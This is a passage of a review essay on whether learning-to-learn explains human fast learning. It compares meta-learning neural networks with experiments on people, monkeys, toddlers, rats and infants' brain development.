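*Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) used the method to test whether a network could learn to combine new words as people do. The words came from a small invented language and stood for coloured circles or for operations on them. If "dax" means a red circle and "fep" means three times, then "dax fep" means three red circles. The word "kiki" swaps the phrases on either side of it. Twenty-five people studied 14 instructions with their answers and then tried to carry out ten new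 ones. They got 80.7% exactly right, and 72.5% when the answer was longer than any they had studied. The experiment took about 23 minutes.

The network was small, with 1.4 million weights. It trained on 100,000 episodes, each with a randomly generated language, none of which was the language in the human experiment. It then gave the right answer 82.4% of the time, and 77.8% when the answers were longer. It also made some of the same mistakes as people, such as translating each word into exactly one circle, though that mistake made up 56% of its errors and 24% of theirs.

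Some of the network's resemblance to people comes from how Lake and Baroni trained it. They mixed the kinds of wrong answers people give into its practice examples, at about the rate people give them. The network's accuracy is more impressive than its human-like errors, because a version that always chose its most probable answer got every instruction right.

In a separate test, a network had to use the verb "jump" in new phrases after seeing one example of it. A network that had practised failed 0.2% of the time, compared with 99% for the same kind of network without practice. But practice helped only with the kinds of generalisation it covered. The network that had practised failed every time when the test required longer sequences than those in training, or new and more complex sentence structures.

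The network also needed a lot of data before it could learn quickly. It trained on 100,000 episodes of up to 24 instructions each, or as many as 2.4 million instructions, and went through them 50 times. Lake and Baroni call the procedure "not developmentally plausible", since no child works through thousands of miniature languages. Still, children meet new words all the time and get better at learning them as they grow, which is roughly what we would expect from meta-learning. Irie and Lake leave open whether a child's surroundings provide the right practice and enough incentive to benefit from it.

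People also learn some things slowly. A beginner at chess can learn how the knight moves in a minute but needs years to learn to judge a position. *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2025) proposes that a single network does both kinds of learning. When the network can work out a task from the examples in its input, it makes few errors, and because errors are what change its weights, the weights hardly change. When it can't, it makes many errors and learns slowly by changing its weights.

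People learn categories with a simple rule better when examples of each category come together, and categories without a simple rule better when the examples are mixed. A network that learned only by changing its weights did better with mixed examples for both kinds of category. After practising many rule-based tasks, the network showed the human pattern. But the researchers had chosen practice tasks with simple rules and grouped examples, so the advantage of grouping came from their choice of training data.

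### Why the earlier tasks have to vary

Practice on many examples is not the same as practice on many tasks. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) separated the two in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, using a problem simple enough for them to calculate the best possible answer. Each task consists of eight hidden numbers, **w**. The network receives up to 16 examples, each a list of eight numbers **x** and a result *y*, where

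*y* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>8</sub>*x*<sub>8</sub> + noise

The network has to predict each result from the examples before it. The researchers trained networks on different numbers of tasks, up to about a million, and then tested them on new values of **w**.

There are two good ways to solve this. One is to remember every training task and weight each by how well it fits the examples. If *E* is the sum of a task's squared errors on the examples so far and σ² is the variance of the noise, its weight is proportional to exp(−*E*/2σ²), and the prediction uses the weighted average of all the tasks. No method does better when the new task is one of the training tasks, but this one works badly on other tasks. The other way is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that chooses the **w** that minimizes *E* plus σ² times the sum of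 the squared *w*'s. It needs no memory of earlier tasks and works for any **w**.

Networks that trained on up to about 64 tasks behaved as if they had memorised them, and they did poorly on new ones. With more tasks, their predictions moved towards ridge regression. The researchers then doubled and quadrupled the training data by adding more examples of the same tasks. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, the extra data made the networks rely more on memory and do worse on new tasks. Above it, the extra data made them better at new tasks.

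This is surprising because the training never rewarded the general method. Memorising gives the lowest possible error on the training tasks, yet above the threshold the networks learned a method that is less accurate on those tasks but works on all tasks. To test whether the networks had simply run out of room to store the training tasks precisely, Raventós and colleagues compared them with a deliberately blurred version of the memory method. The networks still did better on new tasks.

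As the problems became harder, the threshold also rose much more slowly than the number of possible tasks, which grows exponentially. It was about 16,000 tasks with eight hidden numbers, 33,000 with 16 and 66,000 with 32. A learner may therefore need to see only a tiny fraction of the possible tasks before it can handle the rest.

If something similar holds for children, the variety of their experience matters more than the amount, and repetition might even encourage memorising in a child whose experience is still too narrow. Nobody knows how to count the tasks in a childhood, and Raventós and colleagues say it isn't clear how to count them in a body of text either. Their "new" tasks were all of one type, differing only in the eight numbers, so the experiment tested near transfer and can't show what variety does for a learner who faces a different type of problem.

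### Do learners with realistic practice behave like people?

If people learn quickly because their prior fits the world, a network trained on realistic problems should learn as people do and have the same biases. Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*. They asked a language model, Claude 2, to invent thousands of everyday prediction problems, such as estimating someone's weight from the calories they eat, and supply numbers for each. They trained networks on these problems by meta-learning and compared the networks with people in 15 experiments.

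In some of the experiments, people learn how one quantity depends on another. They learn rising straight lines most easily, then falling lines, and find cyclic patterns hard. About 75% of the problems Claude produced were linear, mostly with positive slopes, and the researchers found similar features in 60 real data sets. A network trained on Claude's problems had an average error of 0.53 on rising lines, 0.93 on falling lines and 1.55 on cycles, the same order of difficulty as for people.

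The network's predictions also matched the curves that people drew through scatter plots better than those of a network trained on problems from a hand-designed prior. For points within the range of the data, its squared distance from the human curves was 0.017, compared with 0.026 for the other network. For points beyond that range, the distances were 0.022 and 0.042.

The results were more mixed when people had to sort objects into categories. Six classic sorting problems had the same order of difficulty for the network as for people. In one data set, the network best explained the choices of an estimated 43% of participants, but an older statistical model was close behind with 41%. In another experiment, people put one of the test objects firmly in one category, while the network favored neither. The network did better on choices between two options, where it best explained the choices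 of 73% of people in one experiment and 63% in another, though some of the competing models were very simple strategies.

Claude learned from human writing, so the problems it generated may reflect how people think about the world as well as how the world is. A network trained on them might resemble people because it absorbed their assumptions. The comparison with real data sets only partly addresses this concern. The networks also lack human limits on attention and memory, which Jagadish and colleagues see as one possible reason for the remaining mismatches.

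The more important difficulty for the question of early experience is that a good match shows only that people's expectations fit their environment. Rising straight lines were presumably as common for our ancestors as they are now, so either evolution or childhood experience could have produced a preference for them. The results therefore support the idea that prior knowledge helps people learn quickly, but they are weak evidence about whether that knowledge came from evolution or childhood.

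### When earlier learning is a handicap

A prior helps when the new task resembles the old ones and can do harm when it doesn't. Suppose a learner has opened many bags and found them all half black and half white, so its prior is Beta(50, 50). If the next bag is entirely black, this learner needs 500 black marbles to reach the confidence of 0.917 that a learner with no expectations reaches after ten.

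Some wrong priors do less harm than this. The learner who expects single-colour bags will be overconfident after the first marble from a mixed bag, but a second marble of the other colour brings the prediction back to one half. The harm is greatest when a prior is both wrong and strong. *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* gives the everyday example of a student who knows Italian and takes up Spanish. The student can guess many Spanish words from similar Italian ones, but this fails for "dog", which is *cane* in Italian and *perro* in Spanish.

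Earlier learning saves examples overall only if the learner faces enough later tasks. If it takes *C* examples and reduces the number needed for each later task from *K* to *k*, the learner comes out ahead once there are more than *C*/(*K* − *k*) later tasks. A learner who draws 64 marbles to find out that bags are uniform, and then saves nine draws on each new bag, is ahead by the eighth new bag. Someone who faces thousands of new tasks over a lifetime can therefore come out ahead even if childhood learning takes many examples. But the formula takes *C* as given, so it doesn't show how efficiently people use data over a lifetime.

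All of these models show that learning earlier tasks can reduce the data needed to learn later ones, but they don't show that children learn this way. Psychologists have tested learning to learn directly in people and animals, and the results of one experiment with toddlers conflict with the marble model. The model predicts that toddlers who play with pairs of same-shaped objects will come to expect objects in a new category to share a shape, whether or not anyone names the objects. In the experiment, only the toddlers who heard names formed this expectation. Kemp and colleagues suggest that the others may not have realised that each pair belonged together, in which case the model leaves out whatever effect names have on children.

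## Experiments that take away or supply prior experience

To test whether earlier learning speeds up later learning in people and animals, researchers have designed tasks in which prior knowledge is useless, and have trained learners on related tasks before giving them a new one.

### A video game without recognisable objects

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, kept players from using prior knowledge by redrawing a simple computer game. In the original game, the player steers a small figure across platforms and up ladders, past spikes and an angry pink creature, to pick up a key and open a door. The figure goes back to the start if it touches the creature, lands on the spikes or falls off the bottom. Players get only the arrow keys and an instruction to finish as quickly as possible, but most people who see a key and a door can guess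 what to do.

The researchers then changed how the game looked while keeping its layout and rules the same. In one version, plain coloured blocks replaced the key, door, spikes, creature and ladders, which hid their meaning. Another version also put a coloured block on every remaining spot on the platforms, so players couldn't tell which blocks were objects worth visiting. A third filled the empty space with textures like those of the platforms and ladders. This hid affordances, meaning what a player can do with things, such as stand on a platform or climb a ladder. A fourth did the same and also gave every platform and ladder a different texture, so someone who had learned to climb one ladder couldn't recognise the next by its appearance. Each version had its own group of 120 players, who each played once.

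| Version of the game | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Positions explored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Meaning hidden (plain blocks) | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Affordances hidden | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Misleading pictures, such as spikes drawn as ice cream | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Affordances hidden, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
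| Meaning hidden, and decoy blocks everywhere | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All of the visual cues hidden | about 20 | about 40 | about 27,000 |

Hiding the meaning of the objects more than doubled the time players took and changed what they did. Nearly everyone reached the key before the door in the original game, but only 42 of 120 people did so when both were shown as blocks. Misleading pictures slowed people down even more than blocks.

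Dubey and colleagues conclude that people rely more on very general assumptions, such as that distinct objects are worth investigating and that things that look alike behave alike, than on specific facts about keys and ladders. This ranking is less secure than it looks, because the versions with decoys and mismatched platforms each hid two things at once. Hiding the objects' meaning by drawing them as plain blocks added 2.5 minutes to players' time and multiplied it by 2.4. Adding decoys to the blocks added another 3.4 minutes but multiplied the time by only 1.8, so which assumption matters more depends on whether one compares minutes or ratios.

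With every visual cue hidden, players wandered almost at random. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. Many of those who finished said they had done so only by memorising the route. The average completion time of 20 minutes probably understates the difficulty, since those who found the game hardest were presumably the most likely to quit.

A cluttered screen might slow down any learner, whatever it knew beforehand. To check this, the researchers ran a reinforcement-learning program through smaller versions of the game. The program started with no knowledge of the world but was designed to seek out situations it couldn't yet predict. It needed about 4 million actions to solve the small game, and hiding the meaning, the objects or the affordances made no significant difference. It took nearly twice as long when the platforms no longer looked alike. The researchers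 attributed this to the program's vision component, which applies the same pattern detectors to every part of the image and so has a built-in prior that things that look alike are alike.

These results show that people rely on prior knowledge, but the knowledge the experiments removed explains only part of the human advantage. In the small game, forty people needed about 3,000 actions, and another forty needed about 6,500 after the researchers replaced the pictures. The program needed about 4 million with either set of pictures. Changing the pictures reduced the human lead from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold. In the larger game, hiding all the visual cues made people 11 times slower, but the program couldn't solve any version of that game, so the human lead can't be measured there.

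What remains could come from a better method of learning or from knowledge that the redrawing did not remove. Players of the hardest version still knew that things fall, that the left arrow moves a figure left and that games have goals. Turning the whole game on its side, so that things fell sideways, raised the time from 1.8 to about 3 minutes, as did reversing the arrow keys. The researchers also built a version that removed visual cues, reversed gravity and scrambled the keys. They found it extremely hard to finish, even though they had played the earlier versions hundreds of times.

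Prior knowledge also hurt people's performance in one game. Thirty players saw a robot and a princess, assumed the princess was the goal and walked straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random found hidden rewards and collected almost four times as much as the players did.

### Schooling and a number puzzle

Disguising the objects in a game can keep players from using what they know about those objects, but it can't remove general skills such as following an explanation. Nam and McClelland, in *What underlies rapid learning and systematic generalization in humans?*, looked for the effects of such skills by studying who learns a new kind of puzzle. They taught one Sudoku technique to 271 people with no experience of the game. A Sudoku grid has nine rows and nine columns, and each row, column and three-by-three box must contain every digit from 1 to 9 once. Participants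 had to work out which digit could go in one marked cell and nowhere else in its row or column. A tutorial explained a single example without stating a general rule. Participants then attempted 25 practice puzzles, with an explanation after every mistake, and 64 test puzzles.

Only 88 people learned to solve the puzzles reliably, but Nam and McClelland estimate that about a third of them had a correct method from the first practice puzzle and more than 90% had one by the tenth. Their performance did not change when the puzzles used different digits. Those who had practised only on rows and were then tested on columns, or the reverse, started at 85% correct and took about 25% longer, but their accuracy and speed had almost fully recovered by the end of the test.

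Success was associated with schooling, especially in mathematics. People who had taken high school algebra solved about ten more of the 89 puzzles than those who hadn't, and having taken geometry was associated with about another ten. Years of education alone explained only 3% of the variation. None of the 40 people who had taken neither subject became a solver, though 13 would be expected to at the overall rate.

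We would see this pattern if mathematics lessons taught people to turn an explanation into a general rule. But nobody assigned these people to take algebra, so the pattern could also arise if those who took it already found abstract reasoning easier or take more care over online tasks. The video game provides stronger evidence because the researchers chose what to hide. The groups that played different versions had no reason to differ in ability, so the changes to the game must have caused the slowdown.

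### Monkeys, toddlers and rats

Researchers who supply the experience can also decide who gets it. Harry Harlow, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin, did the classic experiment of this kind in 1949. *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys* (Medin, 1972) reviews it and its successors. A rhesus monkey saw two objects, one with food beneath it. The food stayed with the same object for several trials, and then the monkey got two new objects and had to start again.

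The monkey could only guess on the first trial with each pair of objects, but it could use the result to choose correctly on the second. Monkeys chose correctly on the second trial 52% of the time in the first eight problems, barely better than chance, and more than 90% of the time in the last 112 of 344 problems. Each problem used new objects, so the answer to one didn't help with the next. The monkeys had learned to move objects and collect food before the experiment began, so they weren't just getting used to the equipment.

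Harlow thought the monkeys had learned how to learn. What they learned could be described as a strategy of staying with an object that had food under it and switching from one that didn't. Medin argued for a less abstract explanation, in which monkeys learn to respond to their own expectation of food, and this carries over from one pair of objects to the next.

Harlow compared the monkeys only with their own earlier performance, but later researchers added control groups. In 1953 Arthur Riopelle gave monkeys 2,000 trials on just six pairs of objects, and afterwards they learned new pairs no better than monkeys without that training. In 1968 Riopelle and Moon gave three groups of four monkeys ten problems a day. One group's problems were all new, while the other two groups had seven familiar problems and three new ones. The first group did better when all three moved on to new objects. Variety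 doesn't always require many objects. Riopelle also had monkeys practise on only four objects in every possible pairing, so that the right choice in one problem was often the wrong choice in the next. After 216 of these problems, they were immediately good at learning about new objects.

In *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention*, Smith, Jones and colleagues (2002) gave toddlers a similar advantage in learning nouns. Everyday objects with the same name usually have a similar shape, even when, like cups, they differ in colour and material. Three-year-olds know this and apply a new name to other things of the same shape, but 17-month-olds don't yet do so reliably.

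Eight children of that age came to the laboratory once a week for seven weeks. At each visit they played for five minutes with each of four pairs of unfamiliar objects, a little over two hours in all. The two objects in a pair had the same shape but differed in colour and texture, and the experimenter called both by one invented name, such as "dax". Eight other children had no training. After the seven weeks, the experimenter showed every child a new object with a new name and asked for another one like it. The child could choose an object with the same shape, the same colour or the same texture. The trained children chose the same shape 70% of the time and the untrained children 34%, where guessing would give 33%.

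The training also seemed to help outside the laboratory. Over eight weeks, the trained children learned an average of 41 new object names, according to their parents, compared with 14 for the others. The two groups learned similar numbers of other words.

Parents who had watched the sessions might have started naming more things at home. Smith and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 24 children in three groups, who all made the same number of visits. One group had the original training. Another played with the same objects without hearing any names, and the third heard names for groups of objects that shared a colour or a texture. When tested on new objects with new names, children in the three groups chose the same shape 65%, 32% and 34% of the time. The first group also learned object names faster at home. (The second group is the one whose behaviour the marble model failed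 to predict.)

Each group had only eight children, so the size of the effect is uncertain, and the researchers point out that their invented categories followed shape more consistently than real ones do. Still, this experiment tests the claim about childhood more directly than most, because the learners were very young and what they learned helped them with an ordinary childhood task.

Rats also learn new facts faster when they already have a framework for them. In *Schemas and memory consolidation* (2007), Tse, Langston and colleagues taught rats where six flavours of food were buried in a sandy arena. A rat tasted one flavour in a start box, then had to find the place where more of it was buried. Learning all six places took about a month. After that, the rats could learn the places of two new flavours from one trial each and still remember them a day later.

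The new memories also became permanent unusually quickly. Rats need the hippocampus, a brain structure, to form memories of this kind, and they usually keep needing it for weeks. Rats that lost the hippocampus two days after the single trial still remembered the new places, but rats that lost it after three hours did not.

Experienced rats might learn faster just because they are used to being in arenas. To rule this out, the researchers trained the same nine rats in two rooms. In one room each flavour stayed in the same place, and in the other the researchers moved the flavours around every two sessions. They then introduced two new flavours in each room, again with one trial each. A day later the rats dug in the right places in the first room but not in the second.

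The rats' framework worked only in the arena where they had learned it. When experienced rats moved to a new arena with different flavours and landmarks, they learned about as slowly as beginners. What they had acquired was closer to a map than to the skill Harlow's monkeys learned, which worked on any pair of objects.

### Varied practice at reaching

In *Motor Task Variation Induces Structural Learning*, Braun, Aertsen and colleagues (2009) had students reach for targets on a screen with a cursor they controlled by hand. For one group, the cursor moved at an angle to the hand, so a straight push might send it to the left. The angle changed at random every eight reaches and could be anything up to 90 degrees in either direction. A second group had a normal cursor. For a third group, the computer rotated, stretched and skewed the cursor's movements, but these students met 60-degree rotations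 as often as the first group did. After 800 reaches, all three groups had to adapt to a fixed 60-degree rotation.

The first group made smaller errors than the others over the first ten reaches and moved faster. The third group gained nothing from having met the same 60-degree rotation before. These students' errors over a whole movement resembled those of people who had practised with a normal cursor. Braun and colleagues report the differences as error curves and significance tests, so there is no simple figure such as the number of reaches saved.

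The rotations averaged zero, so learning only the average would not have helped. The first group must have learned that the cursor rotates, which left them only the angle to work out. The benefit seems to be largely conscious. People who have experienced many rotations quickly realise that they should aim to one side of the target.

Practice also affected what people tried next. In another experiment, students practised either with rotations to the left and right or with rotations up and down. When they were then given the other kind, their first corrections were partly in the direction they had practised, which did not help.

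The control groups in these experiments had as much practice as the trained groups, or nearly as much, but their practice had no common pattern to learn. The rats in the second room had to relearn the places every two sessions, and the students in the third group could never be sure what the cursor would do. Medin cites a more extreme case, in which squirrel monkeys had 3,000 trials with either one object or 500, and food appeared at random half the time. Both groups were then slower than untrained monkeys at learning how to learn. Even with 500 objects, the monkeys could learn only that choosing carefully made no difference. So variety helps when the tasks have something in common, as they did for the networks that Raventós and colleagues trained.

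### The same lessons for people and networks

Experiments like these can use neural networks as well as people. In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026) gave the same lessons to people and to small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The learner sees a picture in the middle of a ring of seven pictures and seven numbers. The right answer is the number three steps clockwise from the matching picture in the ring. A learner can work out this rule or memorise which number goes with which picture.

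What people and networks learned depended on how varied the training pictures were. After training with every picture equally common, people applied the rule correctly to 86% of new pictures, compared with 10% expected from guessing. After training dominated by a few pictures, people answered correctly 97% of the time when they had to rely on memory, but only 17% of the time on new pictures. The networks' results were nearly the same. When half of the training was varied and half repetitive, 34% of people and 62% of networks learned both the rule and the individual answers.

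Then the researchers gave the two halves one after the other. People who started with the varied half learned the rule better than people who ended with it, and memorised the repeated pictures just as well. Neither order helped the networks. When the varied half came first, they learned the rule but gradually lost it as they memorised the repeated pictures.

In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 207 people learn to sort pictures of bugs into good and bad, and trained a separate neural network on the same 240 examples, in the same order, that each person saw. One feature, such as the shape of the wings, gave the right answer for six of the eight kinds of bug, and the other two were exceptions. Some people saw few exceptions at first and more later, some saw a steady mixture, and some saw most of the exceptions at the beginning. By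 the final test, 65% of the first group had learned both the rule and its exceptions, compared with 44% of the second and 19% of the third. The figures for the networks were 51%, 41% and 29%.

People who saw the exceptions late became better at sorting every kind of bug. The corresponding networks improved on the exceptions but became slightly worse on ordinary bugs, which had been rarer towards the end of training. This loss disappeared when the researchers gave all the networks a final block with the usual mixture, so the networks had been biased towards the most recent training examples.

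A second experiment supplied some prior experience by having 1,027 people learn to sort a different set before starting on the bugs. Some learned a rule about one feature, and others learned a harder rule that depended on how two features combined. When ordinary bugs and exceptions came in a steady mixture, 42% of the people who had learned the simple rule mastered the new task, compared with 51% of those who had learned the harder one. When the exceptions came late, the figures were 79% and 73%. Networks with the same two kinds of earlier training also benefited more from seeing exceptions late if they had first learned the simple rule. Rubruck and colleagues had tuned the networks to match people in the first experiment and changed only the rate of careless errors for the second, so the resemblance in the second is better evidence.

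People and networks differed more in Nam and McClelland's experiment. The researchers trained a network designed for Sudoku on the same narrow range of puzzles that people had practised on. It transferred almost perfectly to new rows, columns and cells, because its designers had built in the assumption that position doesn't matter. But it couldn't solve a single puzzle with new digits, and it needed 300 different puzzles to match the human solvers. A second network, with a built-in assumption that digits are interchangeable, had no trouble with new digits. It needed only 25 puzzles, as many as people had, but had to process them about 40,000 times. New kinds of puzzle slowed people down a little, and then they adjusted.

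These comparisons bear on the premise that people have an ordinary learning method and merely know more. Children's experiences come in a fixed order, yet a child who learns to read doesn't forget how to walk. Engineers usually keep networks from forgetting by shuffling the training data, but a person's experiences can't be shuffled. If people keep old skills better while learning new ones, part of what makes their early experience useful may be the way they store it. But although both got the same lessons in these studies, the networks were tiny and started from random weights, while the people had decades of practice at keeping one skill while learning another.

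### The limits of transfer

All of the successful training so far resembled the task that followed. Far transfer, in which learning one thing helps with something very different, has a much worse record. In 1901 the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had people practise judging the areas of rectangles until they were much more accurate. When the same people judged other shapes or larger areas, they had improved only about a third to a half as much. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice at one task helps with another only to the extent that the two share particular elements.

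In the 1920s, schools often justified teaching Latin and geometry by saying that they trained the mind in general. Thorndike tested this in 1924 by giving more than 8,000 American high-school pupils a reasoning test twice, a year apart. Their gains hardly depended on which subjects they had studied. This counts against the idea that algebra lessons made Nam and McClelland's solvers better at learning puzzles, although a reasoning test may miss a specific skill such as following a worked example.

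Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet have since reviewed modern studies of activities that people expect to sharpen the mind. Their review of chess lessons for schoolchildren (2016) found an average benefit of 0.34 standard deviations in mathematics, reading and other mental skills, enough to move a child from the middle of the class to about the 63rd percentile. But few of the studies gave the comparison group another new activity, so excitement or extra attention could explain the gains. Their review of music lessons (2020) covered 54 studies with nearly 7,000 children. Once they allowed for the quality of the studies, the benefit was about zero.

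The same is true of working memory training, which exercises the ability to hold information in mind while using it. In healthy children, Sala and Gobet (2017) found gains of 0.46 standard deviations on similar memory tasks and 0.12 on other abilities. Skilled chess players and musicians score higher than average on tests of mental ability, but the reviewers attribute this mostly to cleverer people being more likely to take up such activities or persist with them. Nam and McClelland's algebra pupils may have differed from other people in the same way.

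### Could years do what weeks do not?

These failures seem to count against the developmental pre-training hypothesis, which claims that early experience helps with nearly everything. One reply is that the training is far too short. A 30-hour chess course adds about one part in 1,800 to a twelve-year-old's 55,000 waking hours. If experience helps people in the way that data help a network, with smaller gains from each extra hour, researchers should not expect to detect the effect of thirty more. The children in the comparison group have had their 55,000 hours too. A chess study therefore measures the effect of a little more experience, whereas the hypothesis concerns what would happen to someone who had none.

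Breadth of experience is probably more important than length. Riopelle's monkeys showed that thousands of trials on a few problems may teach little. A chess player practises one game, while a child moves between hundreds of activities, such as pouring water, hiding from a sister and explaining a joke. If Thorndike and Woodworth were right that transfer depends on shared elements, a person with enough different experience will rarely face a task that shares nothing with earlier ones. On this view, childhood makes people quick learners through many near transfers, and the hypothesis doesn't need far transfer.

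This reply also makes the hypothesis harder to test, because no one can run a twelve-year experiment. Schooling is the closest substitute. In *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (2018), Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob pooled 42 datasets on more than 600,000 people. They chose studies that could separate the effects of school from those of ability, for example by comparing people before and after a country raised its school-leaving age. Each extra year of education raised IQ scores by about 1 to 5 points.

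A year of varied lessons, which takes perhaps thirty times as many hours as a chess course, does improve performance on tests that pupils haven't specifically practised. This is some support for the idea that long, broad experience has general effects. But IQ tests have a lot in common with schoolwork, including vocabulary, arithmetic and sitting still to do written work, so some of the gain may be near transfer. A higher score also doesn't show that someone needs fewer examples to learn a new task, which is what the hypothesis is about. And a year of school adds to the experience of a child who already learns quickly, so the gain of 1 to 5 points is weak evidence about what the first few years of life contribute.

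### Learned in childhood or inherited

The experiments that remove knowledge don't show by themselves where that knowledge came from. Some of it must have come from experience, since nobody is born knowing that keys open doors or that the left arrow moves a figure left. But hiding the meaning of the objects added only 2.5 minutes to players' times and reversing the arrows added a little over one, compared with about 18 for hiding all the visual cues. Much of the rest of their speed depended on assumptions about objects and similarity that evolution could have supplied. Dubey and colleagues note that the assumptions they rank as most important are also the first to appear in infancy. Babies treat objects as connected wholes at about two months and start grouping things by similarity at three to five months, but they don't recognise objects quickly and accurately until 18 to 24 months. The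 researchers take this as a sign that infants build up their knowledge step by step. But knowledge that appears at two months and matters for almost every task is also the best candidate for an inherited prior.

Experiments that supply experience show that learners can acquire a useful prior within hours or weeks, but they don't show that children acquire theirs the same way. In about two hours of play, Smith and colleagues' toddlers learned a tendency that other children develop by the age of three. Untrained children may develop it by hearing names for cups and balls, as Smith and colleagues believe, but the experiment can't rule out that it would also have emerged as their brains matured.

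Every learner in these experiments also came to the training with some earlier experience and brain development. Harlow, Harlow and colleagues (1960), in *Performance of infant rhesus monkeys on discrimination learning, delayed response*, tried to teach monkeys between 60 and 360 days old how to learn. Monkeys reached their best performance at learning a first pair of objects by about 150 days of age. But no age group learned how to learn as well as adults do, and the youngest hardly learned it at all. Adults may do better because they have had years of ordinary experience for the training to build on, or because their brains are fully grown.

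## What newborns, infants and young children learn quickly

Young monkeys learned more slowly than adults, as the developmental account predicts, but brain maturity could explain that too. Age comparisons are more informative when young learners do surprisingly well. Years of experience can't explain how a baby learns something in two minutes, and a four-year-old who does better than an adult shows that extra years can hinder learning.

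### Are babies pre-training?

Foals can walk on their first day, but human babies take about a year. The traditional explanation is that walking upright limits the width of the mother's pelvis, so babies must be born before their heads grow too big, while their brains are still immature. Cusack and colleagues reject this explanation because they think newborn brains are fairly mature.

Part of their evidence comes from a model of 271 events in brain development, such as the formation of new neurons, across 18 species of mammal. The events happen in much the same order in every species, and the model's predicted dates correlate almost perfectly with the real ones. Birth comes at a different point in the sequence for each species, and later in humans than in many others. By birth, most parts of the human brain have produced their neurons and the long fibres that connect them, although many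 synapses and much of the insulation around the fibres develop over the following year. Brain scans show that a newborn's main connections are laid out much like an adult's. Even in premature babies, touching different limbs activates different parts of the brain.

Cusack and colleagues propose that the brain is already learning during the helpless months, in a self-supervised way. They reach this conclusion partly by ruling out other kinds of learning. Babies know too few words before about eight months for names to teach them much, and they can't move well enough to learn many actions from rewards. But they already get plenty of information from their senses. The researchers propose two stages. In the first, the brain builds general representations of the world without connecting them to words or actions. In the second, which begins around the end of the first year, it makes those connections,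 and walking and talking develop quickly.

Simulated robots provide an analogy for infant learning. A network that has learned to walk through trial and reward has to start again to learn to run, whereas one that first watches movement without acting can adapt to either task with a little further training. On this view, a baby's helplessness is useful because it leaves time for general learning.

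The theory predicts that parts of the temporal and frontal lobes, which help adults classify things and choose actions, should become involved only after the helpless period. It also predicts that babies' brain responses should at first resemble those of networks trained without labels. Cusack and colleagues note that macaque monkeys represent what they see much as people do despite a shorter helpless period, which does not fit the theory easily.

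### Babies with goals

In *'Helpless' infants are active, goal-directed agents*, Zettersten, Foushee and Goddu accept that newborn brains are relatively mature and that babies learn from regularities in what they see and hear, but they dispute the claim that this learning is at first cut off from action. Within weeks of birth, babies cry in ways that bring adults to them, and between two and five months they begin making sounds specifically to get a response. In the experiments that Xu and Triesch (2026) set out to model in *Infants and Mobiles*, babies of two to three months kicked more when their kicks moved a mobile above the cot. They were learning from the consequences of an action well before the second stage is supposed to begin.

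Babies also seem to need more than exposure to speech to learn its sounds. In 2003 Patricia Kuhl and colleagues had nine-month-old Americans play with Mandarin speakers for five hours, spread over twelve sessions. Afterwards the babies could distinguish two Mandarin sounds about as well as babies growing up in Taiwan. Babies who got the same material from a television or a loudspeaker showed no measurable learning. The recordings should have helped if the brain were only collecting statistics.

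Zettersten and colleagues also point out that some babies walk months earlier than others. If a long period without action were valuable preparation, early walkers should do worse in some way later, yet they tend, if anything, to talk earlier. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because some babies may mature faster in general. Walking also brings new experience, since a baby who can carry a toy across the room gives its parents something to talk about. And a few months' difference between healthy babies may be too small to reveal any harm.

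The two-stage theory also has a problem if development has no distinct stages. Liu, Raz and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence for discontinuity between infants and adults*, argue against any sharp break. However, recordings from newborn rats show that the motor cortex responds to sensations long before it helps control movement, much as the theory would suggest.

This argument matters less for developmental pre-training in general than for Cusack and colleagues' version of it. Babies who choose what to look at and learn from adults' replies are still gaining experience that could make later learning faster.

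### What two months of looking might teach

Cusack's laboratory has since scanned the brains of an unusually large number of babies. In *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months*, O’Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026) showed awake babies pictures from 12 categories, such as cats, trees and shopping carts, with three examples of each. They had usable scans from 101 babies at about two months and 44 at nine months.

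The researchers measured how similar the brain's responses were to each pair of pictures, which gave a map of the things the brain treats as alike, and then compared the maps of different age groups. In the part of the visual system that adults use to recognise objects, the babies' map had a correlation with the adults' of 0.58 at two months and 0.65 at nine months. The babies' brains grouped pictures by category even after the researchers allowed for size, colour and simple features of shape. The division between living and non-living things was weak at two months, with a correlation of 0.20, but rose to 0.55 at nine months and 0.66 in adults.

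O'Doherty and colleagues then compared the babies with a neural network. A network trained on photographs matched the babies' brain responses better than the same network with random weights, so their brains were responding to features that can be learned from images. Training without labels worked about as well as training with them, and some layers of the label-free network matched babies' responses better than they matched adults'. Janini and Cichy (2026) similarly found in *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex* that networks trained without labels developed units that respond to faces or to scenes and have most of the characteristics of the corresponding brain regions.

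But a network's ability to learn these things doesn't show that babies learn them the same way. At the rate Cusack and colleagues assume, a baby of 2.4 months has seen about 260,000 new objects. That is a fifth of the number of photographs in ImageNet, and the baby saw them with blurred vision and poor colour perception. O'Doherty and colleagues doubt that experience alone could have produced the categories. They suggest that babies may start with a rough ability to tell kinds of things apart, which would make the details easier to learn.

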